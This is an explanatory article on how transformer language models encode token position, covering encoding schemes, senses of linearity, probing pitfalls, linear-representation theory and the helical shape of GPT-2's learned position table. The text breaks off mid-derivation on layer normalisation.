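# How transformers encode token position, and why the code is linear or helical

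## What is a position code, and what would make it linear?

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most large language models, takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers), passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and then assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Those probabilities depend on word order, since "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words but lead to different continuations. The vectors therefore need to include some information about each token's position. The position code is the part of a token's vector that depends on the token's place in the text and would be the same for any other token in that place.

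Position codes often have recognisable shapes. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, learned position vectors that lie along a helix. *The Double Helix inside the NLP Transformer* (2023) reports another three-dimensional helix in the second attention layer of a translation model's decoder. In many models, a weighted sum of the entries in a token's vector approximates the token's number in the text. This is a little odd, because training rarely requires a language model to output that number.

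### The parts of a transformer that matter here

*Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives pseudocode for a GPT-2-style model. The outline below follows it with small simplifications, such as dropping constant offsets. Each token in the vocabulary has its own trained vector, called the embedding. This is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector kept for each token, to which every layer adds its output. Many papers call the residual stream the hidden state. Here h_t stands for the residual stream at position t.

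Two kinds of layer alternate. A feed-forward layer transforms each token's vector separately, with the same weights at every position, so it cannot compare one token with another. Attention is the part that moves information between tokens. For token i it multiplies h_i by a trained matrix W_Q to form a query. For each token j it multiplies h_j by two more matrices to form a key, W_K·h_j, and a value, W_V·h_j. The attention score is the dot product of query and key:

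s_ij = (W_Q·h_i) · (W_K·h_j) / √d

where d is the length of the query. The score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in h_i while h_j stays fixed, and the other way round. A function called the softmax then turns token i's scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the layer adds a weighted average of the values, after one more linear map, to token i's residual stream. A model runs many such units, called heads, in parallel.

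Models that write text from left to right also have a causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The mask sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, and the softmax turns those scores into weights of zero. Encoders such as BERT, which are trained to fill in blanked-out words, have no causal mask, so every token attends to the whole passage.

GPT-2 applies layer normalisation before each layer. The normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a trained scale and offset. Every step is linear (strictly, affine, meaning linear plus a constant) except the division, because the divisor depends on the vector itself. So a quantity that runs along a straight line in the residual stream is stretched or shrunk before it reaches the next layer, by a factor that differs somewhat from token to token.

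The unembedding comes last and is a linear map from the residual stream to one score, or logit, per vocabulary token. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities, so the difference between two tokens' logits equals their log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Attention, feed-forward layers and the unembedding all begin with a matrix multiplication. Apart from the rescaling by layer normalisation, each can read anything stored along a direction of the residual stream with that first multiplication.

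### Why attention needs help with word order

The score formula uses the indices i and j only to identify which tokens' vectors to multiply, not as numbers. Li (2026), in *Position Encoding in Transformers*, writes the consequence as Attn(PX) = P·Attn(X), where X is the matrix whose rows are the token vectors and P is any reordering of those rows. Shuffling the input of an unmasked attention layer therefore produces the same output vectors in the shuffled order. Feed-forward layers and layer normalisation process each token separately, so the whole model has this property too. Without a position signal, "dog" gets the same vector in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog". Phuong and Hutter describe such a model as perceiving sequences as "bags of words".

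Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) measured how much this worsens predictions in practice in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*. They trained an unmasked fill-in-the-blank model on passages of 128 tokens and measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options it is choosing among. The perplexity was 4.06 with a learned table of position vectors and 147.18 with no position signal.

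The causal mask breaks the symmetry, as *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) notes. In "dog bites man", "dog" can attend only to itself, but in "man bites dog" it can attend to all three words. A single masked layer still gives the last token only an unordered collection of the tokens before it. A second layer adds some information about their order, because each earlier token's vector now depends on what came before it. When Haviv and colleagues trained left-to-right models with 1.3 billion parameters, removing the position signal barely changed perplexity, which was 13.10 without it and 13.05 with a learned table. The mask alone evidently supplies a good deal of information about order.

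### Four ways of supplying position

The original transformer, introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), adds a fixed vector of sinusoids to each token's embedding. The vector is built from pairs sin(ωt) and cos(ωt), where t is the token's position and each pair has its own frequency ω, with wavelengths from 2π to 10,000·2π tokens. The high-frequency pairs separate neighbouring tokens, and the low-frequency pairs separate distant parts of the text.

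A learned table replaces the formula with one vector per position, which training adjusts like any other weight. BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 use such tables, and Vaswani and colleagues found that the table and the formula gave nearly identical results in translation. The table has no vectors for positions past its last row. The design also doesn't force neighbouring rows to be similar, so any smooth curve in the table came from training.

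Rotary encoding (RoPE) adds nothing to the embeddings. Inside each attention layer it rotates queries and keys by angles proportional to position, so that the rotation contributes only relative distance to their product. Li, in a survey prepared with the help of OpenAI's Codex, finds that openly documented left-to-right models have mostly settled on it since 2022, among them the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. (ALiBi, a rival used in BLOOM, subtracts from each score a penalty proportional to distance, and likewise leaves the embeddings alone.)

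The last option, known as NoPE (no position encoding), is to supply no position code and rely on the causal mask. Kimi K3, a 2026 model, comes close to this. Li lists it as having no explicit position encoding in the queries and keys of its attention layers, but its other layers process the text recurrently, with a built-in decay, and so provide information about token order.

The important distinction for what the residual stream contains is whether the model adds position before the first layer. Sinusoidal encodings and learned tables add an absolute position to every token's vector at that point. With rotary encoding or NoPE, the residual stream starts with no position information, and the layers compute any absolute position that appears there later.

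### Three senses of "linear"

A single residual vector mixes position with the meaning of the token and its context. To isolate position, researchers usually average the vectors at position t over many texts and subtract the overall average, which gives the positional mean vector. Someone who calls the resulting code linear may have any of these claims in mind:

- (a) There is a fixed direction w such that w·h_t ≈ at + b. Measured along that direction, each token sits one equal step beyond the last.
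- (b) The positional mean vectors lie mostly in a few directions out of the hundreds or thousands available, called the position subspace.
- (c) One fixed linear or affine map takes the code at position t to the code at t + 1, and it is the same map for every t.

The claims come apart, as four simple codes show.

| Code | Formula | (a) Direction gives t | (b) Few dimensions | (c) Same map for every step |
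|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | t·v | yes | yes, one | yes: add v |
| Circle | (cos ωt, sin ωt) | no | yes, two | yes: rotate by ω |
| Helix | (cos ωt, sin ωt, ct) | yes, along the axis | yes, three | yes: rotate by ω and add c |
| Reciprocal | 1/t | no | yes, one | no |

The simplest counting device produces the reciprocal of the position. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proves that one causal attention head is enough to recover absolute position. In the construction, all keys are identical, so the head attends equally to the t tokens available to it. A special first token has a value of 1 and the rest have a value of 0, so the average is 1/t. This number identifies the position exactly in a single dimension, but over positions 1 to 1,000 the best straight-line prediction of t from 1/t accounts for only about 6% of the variance. Also, no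 fixed rule of the form ax + b takes each position's code to the next. The only such rule that takes 1 to 1/2 and 1/2 to 1/3 is x/3 + 1/6, which takes 1/3 to 5/18 instead of 1/4.

A fixed map for every step, sense (c), is the property that Vaswani and colleagues wanted from their sinusoids. They guessed that it would make attending by relative position easy to learn, because for any offset k the code at t + k is a linear function of the code at t. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) writes the map out for one sine and cosine pair:

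sin(ω(t + k)) = cos(ωk)·sin(ωt) + sin(ωk)·cos(ωt)

cos(ω(t + k)) = −sin(ωk)·sin(ωt) + cos(ωk)·cos(ωt)

The coefficients depend on k but not on t, so the same 2×2 rotation works at every position in the text. The code needs both the sine and the cosine because both appear on the right-hand side.

Very few curves have this property. A blog post from the trading firm Jane Street derives the possible encodings for queries and keys, assuming that the encoding is linear, varies continuously, and affects the attention score only through the offset between two tokens. Shifting by s and then by t must then equal shifting by s + t, so the shift by t must be a matrix exponential, exp(tG), for some fixed matrix G. This allows three kinds of behaviour: exponential growth or decay, rotation (with or without decay), and growth in powers of t. The post illustrates the last kind with a hockey puck sliding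 without friction. The puck's state consists of its position and velocity, and the same matrix adds the velocity to the position at every tick.

The same algebra applies to a position code in the residual stream if, for each offset s, a single linear map shifts the code by s tokens from any position, and that map varies smoothly with s. The map can then be written as e^{sG}, where G is a fixed matrix. Constant-velocity motion gives a line, rotation gives a circle, and the two together give a helix. No choice of G gives a code that varies as 1/t, where t is the token's position.

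Senses (a) and (c) mean little unless (b) also holds. Suppose a model gave every position its own axis, with a 1 on that axis and zeros elsewhere. Setting w = (1, 2, 3, …) would recover t perfectly, and a matrix that moves each axis to the next would perform every step, but the code would have no meaningful shape. Much the same is true of any table with more dimensions than positions. The 1.3-billion-parameter models of Haviv and colleagues had 2,048 dimensions and 1,024 positions, so an exact w exists for their learned table, whatever curve it follows, unless some of the position vectors are linearly dependent. A code needs explaining when it satisfies (a) or (c) in only a few dimensions.

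### What a probe can show

Researchers usually look for position with a linear probe, a linear map fitted to predict a quantity, here the token's position, from hidden states. The standard score is R², the share of the variance in true positions that the predictions explain, where 1 is a perfect fit. For example, *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) uses probes to predict a token's position in the document, its segment, and its position within the segment. It fits the probes on 400 documents of 512 tokens each and scores them on another 100.

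A high R² invites the conclusion that position lies along a straight line. It may not. Take a code with a single varying component, cos(πt/T), over positions 0 to T. The component falls from 1 to −1 along half a wave, flat at both ends and steep in the middle, and its best linear readout is

t ≈ T/2 − (4T/π²)·cos(πt/T)

To get R², write x = t/T, which is spread evenly over 0 to 1 and has variance 1/12. The cosine has variance 1/2, and its covariance with x is −2/π². R² is the squared covariance divided by the product of the variances:

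R² = (4/π⁴) / (1/24) = 96/π⁴ ≈ 0.986

A readout with an R² of 0.986 can still have systematic errors, though most readers of a results table would take that score for a straight line with a little noise. With T = 1,000, the typical error is about 35 positions. The readout gives 95 for the first token and moves by only 5 over the first 50 tokens. Near either end of the text, it hardly distinguishes one token from its neighbours.

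The fit also improves quickly with more slow waves. Adding one more, cos(3πt/T), lifts R² to 0.998. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They study the vectors of words for months, years and places, but the mathematics also applies to token positions. When the leading components of a representation are sinusoids of increasing frequency, the best linear probe on the first r of them computes the truncated Fourier series of the function f(x) = x, and its error is the sum of the terms left out. They checked the predicted decline in error on words for historical years, in embeddings trained on Wikipedia. A linear probe could decode the year even though the vectors followed a rippled curve.

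R² is 6/π², or about 0.61, for a circle that goes round exactly once between 0 and T, but 0.006 for one that goes round ten times. So the "no" for the circle in column (a) is reliable for a code that winds repeatedly, but not for a gentle arc.

To tell an arc from a line, one can plot the probe's errors against t, which shows a bend that a single R² hides. Another way is to fit the probe on early positions and test it on later ones, because a line continues at the same slope while the cosine flattens and then turns back. Splitting the data by document, as in *Give it Space!*, guards against memorising particular texts but not against mistaking an arc for a line, because every test position also occurs in training. The number of components also matters. Karkada and colleagues show that once a probe has as many components as training examples, its training error drops to almost nothing while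 its error on new examples peaks.

A non-linear probe can show that hidden states contain position information, but not what form it takes. Haviv and colleagues trained a small two-layer neural network to sort hidden states into 1,024 classes, one per position. By the middle layers, it did about as well on the model without position encoding as on the one with a learned table. Both models therefore encode position, but a network of this kind can recover position t from 1/t or from points on a circle, so two models with quite different geometry could get the same score.

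### Three candidate explanations

A few directions of the residual stream often hold nearly all of the information about position, arranged so that a linear map can recover t or move the code one token on. Position has no obvious reason to be linear in any of these senses. A model could store it as 1/t, or spread it over a thousand separate axes, and a later layer with enough non-linear capacity could still use it. On the output account, training makes features in general linear, including position, because the softmax output layer turns linear directions into log-odds. On the attention account, the cause is earlier in the network, where attention reads the residual stream through linear maps and depends on relative distance, which favours codes that a fixed matrix can shift. On the by-product account, nothing rewards a readable position, and it arises from regularities in the text, from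 the similarity of neighbouring vectors, which *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) emphasises, or from the causal mask. In *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023), the mask left position detectable even in an untrained network fed random vectors.

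## What does the output-layer explanation of linear features say about position?

The output account rests on the equality between logit differences and log-odds. Let h be the hidden state at the end of the network, after the final layer normalisation, and let u_v be the unembedding vector of token v, so that the logit of v is u_v·h. The softmax then gives

P(v) = exp(u_v·h) / Σ_k exp(u_k·h)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary and is the same for every token, so it cancels from the ratio of two probabilities. Taking logarithms leaves

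log(P(v) / P(w)) = (u_v − u_w)·h

This holds for any pair of tokens in any model with this output layer, trained or untrained. Training determines how the log-odds should vary from one text to the next. The model must then produce an h whose dot product with the fixed direction u_v − u_w gives the right log-odds, because the output layer uses h only through such products.

Suppose h has two entries, and the tokens "king" and "queen" have the vectors (1, 2) and (−1, 2). Their difference is (2, 0). With h = (0.5, 1), the logits are 2.5 and 1.5, the log-odds are 1, and "king" is about 2.7 times as likely as "queen". With h = (0.5, 3), the logits rise to 6.5 and 5.5, but the log-odds are still 1. A model with only these two tokens could keep position in the second entry of h without affecting its predictions.

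Adding a third token, "monarch", with the vector (0, 2.1) gives the second entry a small effect. The log-odds of "monarch" against "king" are −0.4 when h = (0.5, 1) and −0.2 when h = (0.5, 3). Real models have far more tokens than dimensions, and *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the differences between token vectors span the whole space. On that assumption, two final hidden states that give every token the same probability must be identical. Encoding position in the final hidden state must therefore alter some log-odds, though the change may be tiny along directions in which the token vectors hardly differ.

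### From pairs of tokens to concepts

So far each pair of tokens has its own direction. A concept such as gender covers many pairs, and it is linear if they all share one direction. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) defines this using counterfactual pairs, which are tokens that differ only in the concept. The concept has a linear representation in the unembedding if u_queen − u_king, u_woman − u_man and all similar differences are positive multiples of one vector γ. The log-odds within any pair then equal γ·h times a positive constant, so a single linear probe measures the concept. Park and colleagues found such directions for a range of concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2.

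The definition doesn't explain why the differences should be parallel. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran et al., 2024) offers an explanation. In its model of text, a set of hidden yes-or-no variables, called concepts, determines each next token. Different settings of the concepts always give different tokens, so the value of every concept can be recovered from the token. A context fixes the values of some concepts but not others. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender, and the fixed concepts alone determine the probabilities of "king" and "queen".

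Formally, a map sends each context to a string that marks each concept as 0, 1 or unknown. The model's vector for the context is a function of that string, so two contexts with the same string have the same vector, however much they differ in wording or length.

In this set-up, Jiang and colleagues prove two main results about parallel differences. Theorem 3 assumes that in every context that leaves a given concept open, the model gives all of the concept's counterfactual pairs the same log-odds, namely those of the concept overall. By the identity above, the difference vectors of all the pairs then have the same dot product with each of these context vectors. A vector's dot products with a set of vectors determine its projection onto their span, so the difference vectors have identical, and therefore parallel, projections onto the span of the context vectors.

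The condition holds when all the concepts are statistically independent. For dependent concepts, Jiang and colleagues prove the weaker result that the projected differences lie in a subspace of at most 2^n dimensions, where n is the number of concepts directly linked to the one in question, so three linked concepts give a limit of eight.

Theorem 3 covers only contexts that leave the concept's value undetermined, and the log-odds are the same in all of them. A probe has to distinguish between contexts that determine the value differently, and the projection can discard exactly the directions that separate those contexts. Jiang and colleagues use the projection because, in a context that determines the value, one token of each pair has probability zero, which makes the log-odds infinite.

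Theorem 4 deals with these infinite log-odds. Take two context vectors, f₁ for a context that settles only that the concept is 1, and f₀ for a context that settles only that it is 0. Keep both fixed, write Δ_c for the difference vector of pair c, and train the differences by gradient descent on the loss

Σ_c [exp(−Δ_c·f₁) + exp(Δ_c·f₀)]

Each term can always get smaller, so the difference vectors grow without limit. Every pair has to separate f₁ from f₀, and an earlier result about gradient descent on this kind of loss implies that the direction of each Δ_c approaches the separator with the widest margin. That separator depends only on f₁ and f₀, so all the difference vectors turn towards the same direction, and the cosine between any two of them tends to 1. In Theorem 5, the context vectors are trained as well. They start at right angles to one another and to the difference vectors, and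 f₁ − f₀ converges to the same direction.

The explanation rests on strong assumptions: concepts are binary, the token reveals all of them, and the loss in Theorems 4 and 5 is a simplified part of the real one. The alignment also holds only in the limit of training. In simulations with three to seven concepts, Jiang and colleagues measured average cosines of 0.97 or more between difference vectors. In LLaMA-2, they compared differences between contexts with differences between tokens. Matching concepts aligned better than mismatched ones, but the cosines were much lower than in the simulations.

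Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, found something similar in an image network, where alignment rose and fell during training and levelled off well below 1. In a small linear network that they solved exactly, the final alignment depends on both the inputs and the targets, and is perfect if either already has perfectly parallel differences. A hidden layer can therefore get linear structure from its input, which is closer to the by-product account than to the output account.

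### Where position fits, and where it doesn't

Position can't be one of the concepts in Jiang and colleagues' model, which assumes that the output reveals a concept's value. The word "queen" reveals a gender, but no word reveals that it is the 138th in the text, and no pair of tokens contrasts position 137 with position 138. Park and colleagues' definition has the same limit because it makes the same assumption. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) raises this objection for truthfulness, which also has no natural token pairs. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extend the definition to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether the output is about an animal. This extension still doesn't cover position, because it describes properties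 of the output and position is a property of the context.

Theorems about binary concepts also don't determine whether the code for position is a line or a helix. A binary concept has only two values, and any two points lie on a line, so the only open question is whether the lines for different pairs of points are parallel. Position has hundreds or thousands of values, which may not fall along a single line, in order and evenly spaced.

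One could apply the output-layer explanation to position by writing each position from 0 to 1,023 as ten binary digits, each a yes-or-no concept, but the result would not resemble the smooth helix in GPT-2. If each digit had its own direction, a weighted sum of the digits would give the position exactly. But the step from 511 to 512 flips all ten digits, while the step from 512 to 513 flips only one, so neighbouring positions would often be far apart.

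Liu and colleagues remove the restriction to binary concepts, and they don't require the next token to reveal a concept's value. In their model a concept can take any finite number of values, and the context and the next token together need only come close to determining it. Under some further conditions they prove that

h ≈ A·ℓ + b

where ℓ lists the logarithm of the probability of each combination of concept values, given the context. The matrix A depends on how much likelier each combination is given one token than given a reference token.

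Position can be a concept here, with one value per place in the text. If it is independent of the other concepts and each token is equally common at every position, the position terms cancel and h contains nothing about position. If some tokens are more common at certain positions, the terms remain, but the theorem doesn't put the positions in order. Positions 137 and 138 get similar columns of A only if tokens occur at similar rates in both places, so any smoothness across positions comes from the text.

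Taken strictly, the output-layer explanation implies that the final hidden state doesn't encode position unless position affects the next-token prediction. Jiang and colleagues assume this in their model, where contexts with the same concepts share a vector. It also follows from the log-odds identity if the token vectors span the space and the model's next-token probabilities are exactly the same at different positions.

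Trained networks may retain input factors that are irrelevant to the targets. In the linear network of Yang and colleagues, a factor in the input grows in the hidden layer at a rate proportional to its strength in the targets. An irrelevant factor therefore keeps its initial size, and the readout learns not to use it.

Something like this could happen in a language model. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) keeps the context vectors fixed and trains only the output matrix. When the data allow an exact fit, gradient descent makes the logit differences match the observed log-odds of the tokens that follow each context. Suppose two contexts differ only in position and have the same possible next tokens with the same frequencies, but their vectors h and h′ are different. The trained matrix must then satisfy (u_v − u_w)·(h − h′) = 0 for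 every pair of those tokens v and w. This constraint doesn't cover tokens that never follow either context, so their very small probabilities can still change with position. A faint trace of position in the final hidden state would therefore not be a serious problem for the output-layer explanation, but a strong position code that changed no predictions would be.

### The last layer and the layers before it

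The theorems describe only the vector that the unembedding multiplies, so they don't cover a position code in the middle of the network. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that using them to justify claims about earlier layers goes beyond what anyone has proved. If a model had a clear position code in its middle layers and almost none in its last, the theorems would still be true, but they wouldn't explain the middle-layer code.

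Studies of other features often find the clearest linear structure well before the output. In a seven-layer model trained on the board game Othello, a linear probe for whether a piece belongs to the player whose turn it is was 99% accurate at the fourth layer. In a 28-layer language model, probes for features such as truthfulness and refusal worked best at the fifteenth layer. If the output layer were the main source of linear structure, one would expect the structure to be clearest next to it. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

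Their survey also cites Csordás and colleagues (2024), who found that GRUs, a kind of recurrent network, encode token position in a concentric, non-linear form. A GRU has no attention, so the attention account gives no reason to expect a linear code there. One architecture is weak evidence, but it suggests that learning to generate tokens isn't enough to make position linear in a network's internal state.

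The claims also differ in kind. Jiang and colleagues prove that differences between token vectors align, whereas research on position mostly concerns sense (a), a direction that gives t, and sense (b), a small position subspace. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that evidence for one sense of "linear" doesn't automatically support another. Even at the last layer, applying the theorem to either finding would therefore require further argument.

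### The best reply for the output account

A defender can answer that position does alter some predictions. Titles and greetings tend to come at the start of a document, and closing phrases towards the end. If the log-odds of token v against token w have an average of r(t) at position t, the identity gives

(u_v − u_w)·(average h at position t) = r(t)

The average hidden state must then vary with position, and along the direction u_v − u_w it must follow r(t) exactly. This variation need not change the most likely token, so looking only at that token could miss the effect entirely. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Ma and Wolfinger, 2026) shows that the unembedding divides the final space into cells, one for each token, and h can move a long way inside a cell without changing which token is most likely.

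On this reply, the shape of the code depends on word frequencies. If the log-odds drift at a steady rate through the text, the code in the last layer is a line along the direction of the drift. If they change quickly over the first few tokens and then settle, the code also changes quickly and then settles, much like 1/t. The second pattern seems more likely for ordinary documents. A helix with several turns would need word frequencies that rise and fall at regular intervals, and it's hard to see why they would. The reply is also weaker if training passages begin at arbitrary points in longer documents, because position in the passage is then a poor guide to position in the document. How much of a last-layer code the output account can explain depends on how much position changes real predictions, which has to be measured.

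Every training signal enters the network through the output layer, so attention would never learn to use position unless doing so improved prediction. This doesn't favor the output-layer explanation over the attention explanation, because it is consistent with both. They differ only in which linear map gives the code its form.

### What each account predicts

The three accounts differ most clearly on four kinds of evidence. The predictions for untrained models assume a causal mask and no trained position table. The intervention in the final row removes the position subspace from the vectors used to compute queries and keys, and leaves the rest of the residual stream unchanged. It can show that attention uses the code, but not where the code came from, because a model could learn to rely on a code that the mask already produced.

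| Evidence | Output account | Attention account | By-product account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained models | No linear position code, since the model has not yet learned any log-odds | No organised code, since no head has yet learned to use distance | Position already readable, because the mask treats early and late tokens differently |
| Middle layers | No prediction from the theorems; on a loose extension, a code that gets clearer towards the output | A clear code in few dimensions, in the layers whose heads depend on position | A code wherever the mask, smoothness or the data create one, whether or not any head reads it |
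| Last layers | A code only as strong as position's effect on next-token log-odds, with the same shape as that effect | A code that may fade once no later head needs it | A code that persists unless later layers happen to overwrite it |
| Interventions on attention | Little change in attention patterns; the damage comes from removing position just before the unembedding | Heads that depend on distance lose their patterns, and predictions get worse | Little change, unless the model has learned to use a code that arose without reward |

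## What shape do learned position embeddings take?

The shape of a position code is easiest to study in a learned table. The table contains no words, so researchers don't have to average over texts to isolate position, and nothing in the design favours one shape over another. GPT-2's table has 1,024 rows, one for each position in a passage, and in the smallest version of the model each row is a vector of 768 numbers. Most of the evidence below comes from models released between 2018 and 2022, because newer models rarely have such a table.

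### The helix in GPT-2

Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*, applied principal component analysis to the table. This method subtracts the average row and finds the direction along which the rows differ most. It then finds the direction at right angles to it that captures the most of what is left, and so on. Row t becomes

p_t = p̄ + a₁(t)·v₁ + a₂(t)·v₂ + a₃(t)·v₃ + …

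where p̄ is the average row, the v's are the fixed directions and the a's are the row's coordinates along them. In GPT-2 small, the first three directions hold about 90% of the variance. A plot of the three coordinates shows a helix that runs from the first positions at one end to the last positions at the other. This is strong support for sense (b), that position occupies only a few directions.

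Yedidia made the same plot for nine GPT-2 models, four from OpenAI and five that a group at Stanford trained on a public dataset, OpenWebText. Eight show a clear helix. The curve for GPT-2 XL, the largest of the OpenAI four, is only faintly helical, and Yedidia has no explanation. The Stanford helices are shakier and have more loops, and three dimensions capture less of their variance. The number of loops therefore seems to depend on how a model was trained. *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* reports a helix in a much smaller network with no feed-forward layers, so those layers can't be necessary for the shape.

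Other people had already seen parts of this pattern. A Reddit post pointed out that many single entries of GPT-2's position vectors look like sine waves when plotted against position, and Lukas Finnveden noticed that the similarity between rows rises and falls periodically. Yedidia argues that the helix explains both, and a short calculation confirms it. Take an ideal helix with radius r, turning rate ω and climb c per token, and count t from the middle of the table:

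p_t = p̄ + r·cos(ωt)·v₁ + r·sin(ωt)·v₂ + ct·v₃

Each of the 768 entries is then a constant plus a sine wave plus a steady drift. The dot product of two rows, after subtracting p̄ from both, is

(p_s − p̄)·(p_t − p̄) = r²·cos(ω(s − t)) + c²·st

The cosine term goes up and down with the distance between the two positions.

The real curve departs from this ideal at its ends. Row 0, where GPT-2's usual input has a special marker, is always an outlier, and Yedidia leaves it out of the plots. Row 1,023 is an outlier too. The post on the two-layer model reports the same outlier and suggests that the last position's vector may matter less than the others. No later token can attend to it, and if training passages also end there, the model has no next token to predict from it, so the row would get no training signal.

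The first 100 or so rows of the position embedding tables in OpenAI's models also stray from the helix, which looks frayed at that end. When Yedidia dropped these rows and repeated the analysis, the fraying disappeared and three dimensions explained substantially more of the variance. The results for the Stanford models hardly changed. In OpenAI's models, the embeddings of the earliest positions are further apart and seem to lie partly along different directions, so no single low-dimensional curve describes the whole table.

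### Recovering the position from a row

An ideal helix also satisfies sense (a), because position along its axis gives t directly. A plot can't show how closely the real table meets that condition, but Wang and Chen (2020), in *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?*, had already tested it with linear regression. They compared GPT-2 with two encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, and with the fixed sinusoids of the original transformer. They used 512 positions for each, fitting the regression on four fifths of the rows at a time and testing it on the rest.

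The held-out rows are essential because each row has 768 numbers and there are only about 410 training rows, so almost any table would fit the training rows perfectly.

| Table | Average error in predicting t (tokens) | Wrong answers on which of two positions comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Sinusoids | 0.0 | 5.08% |
| GPT-2 | 1.03 | 1.56% |
| RoBERTa | 6.06 | 7.23% |
| BERT | 34.14 | 19.72% |

Always guessing the middle position would give an average error of 128, so even BERT's table contains a rough linear record of position. GPT-2's error of about one token is good evidence for sense (a), but the regression could use all 768 dimensions, so the result doesn't show that the three leading directions are enough for this accuracy. The evidence is also weaker if the held-out rows were scattered among the training rows, because a smooth curve would then pass the test nearly as well as a straight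 line.

The right-hand column deserves less weight. If a direction gives t exactly, comparing the readings for any two positions also gives their order. The sinusoids' 5% error therefore probably comes from how the classifier was fitted rather than from information missing in the code. Wang and Chen also tried non-linear probes, which overfitted and did worse. They take this as a sign that a linear model is right for position, but a flexible model would overfit on so few rows in any case.

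Wang and Chen found other differences between the encoders and GPT-2. The similarity between rows of the position embedding table is periodic in GPT-2. In BERT, it is high for neighbouring positions and has no clear pattern at longer range. BERT's table also spreads its variance over many more directions. Wang and Chen suggest that an encoder has access to the words on both sides of a blank and can usually fill it from nearby ones, so its position embeddings only need to indicate which tokens are close.

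To test this, they trained new models on passages of 128 tokens, starting each model with one of the three tables and random values for all other weights. The passages used either consecutive rows of the table or every fourth row. On the larger of two datasets, skipping rows raised perplexity from 12.45 to 323.12 with BERT's table and from 12.61 to 14.44 with RoBERTa's. With GPT-2's table, perplexity barely changed, from 25.83 to 25.74.

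This result may not cleanly separate local from absolute position, because rows above 128 are a special case for BERT. BERT was trained mainly on passages of 128 tokens and moved to 512 only late in training, and Wang and Chen found a visible break in its table at row 128. Of the 128 rows in the skipping condition, 96 lie beyond the break. RoBERTa's table has no such break, and skipping rows harmed it far less. GPT-2's stability is also hard to interpret, because the causal mask supplies much of the word order.

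Training settings matter as well as model type. When Wang and Chen trained a simplified RoBERTa with BERT's smaller batch size, its position embeddings looked much like BERT's, but without the break. They infer that large batches give an encoder a clearer position code.

### Dot products that depend on distance

In *The Case for Translation-Invariant Self-Attention in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Wennberg and Henter (2021) computed the dot product of every pair of rows in encoders' position embedding matrices. This gives a square matrix P, where P_ij = p_i·p_j. If the dot product depends only on the distance j − i, every diagonal of P is constant, which makes P a Toeplitz matrix.

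They measure how nearly a table has this property with an R². They find the Toeplitz matrix closest to P by replacing each entry of P with the average of its diagonal, then calculate the share of the variation in P that this matrix explains. In ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, the R² is higher for the second version than for the first, which had less training. A higher R² also goes with better scores on language benchmarks. RoBERTa and another encoder, ELECTRA, show the diagonal pattern much more strongly than BERT does. In most BERT models the pattern is clearest among the first 128 positions, and in the versions that distinguish capital letters, rows 385 to 512 look almost untrained.

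The Toeplitz property bears directly on sense (c), that one fixed map takes each position to the next. Suppose P is exactly Toeplitz. Then rows 1 to n − 1 have the same dot products with one another as rows 2 to n have. Two lists of vectors with identical dot products differ only by a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, so there is a single matrix Q with

p_{t+1} = Q·p_t for every t

A table whose dot products nearly follow the Toeplitz pattern therefore nearly satisfies sense (c), though small errors can add up over many steps.

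It needn't satisfy sense (b), however. If every position had its own axis, P would have ones on the main diagonal and zeros everywhere else, which is a perfect Toeplitz matrix. Tables in which each row resembles only its neighbours can also score well. So Wennberg and Henter can find order in encoders whose variance is spread over many directions, according to Wang and Chen's analysis.

A straight line fails the test because the dot product of s·v and t·v grows with both s and t. Strictly speaking, a helix fails too, because its dot products include the term c²·st. Both still satisfy sense (c), which allows the fixed map to add a constant as well as rotate.

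Wennberg and Henter also measured how much of the table's benefit a function of distance could replace. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, ALBERT scored 83.8 with its table and 78.8 without it. With the table replaced by a learned function of distance, which was added to the attention scores, it scored 81.6. The function recovered a little over half of the loss with 2,160 parameters, compared with the table's 65,536, even though the model had originally been trained with the table.

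### Lengths, and room for the words

If a single rotation takes each row to the next, all rows must have the same length. Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, reports that rows after the first 100 positions have roughly the same length in the small, medium and large GPT-2 models. In the two-layer model, the earliest rows are longer than the rest, and row length falls with position before levelling off.

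Gibson connects the steady length with layer normalisation. Write e for a token's own vector. Leaving aside constants that later weights can absorb, the first attention layer receives

(e + p_t) / |e + p_t|

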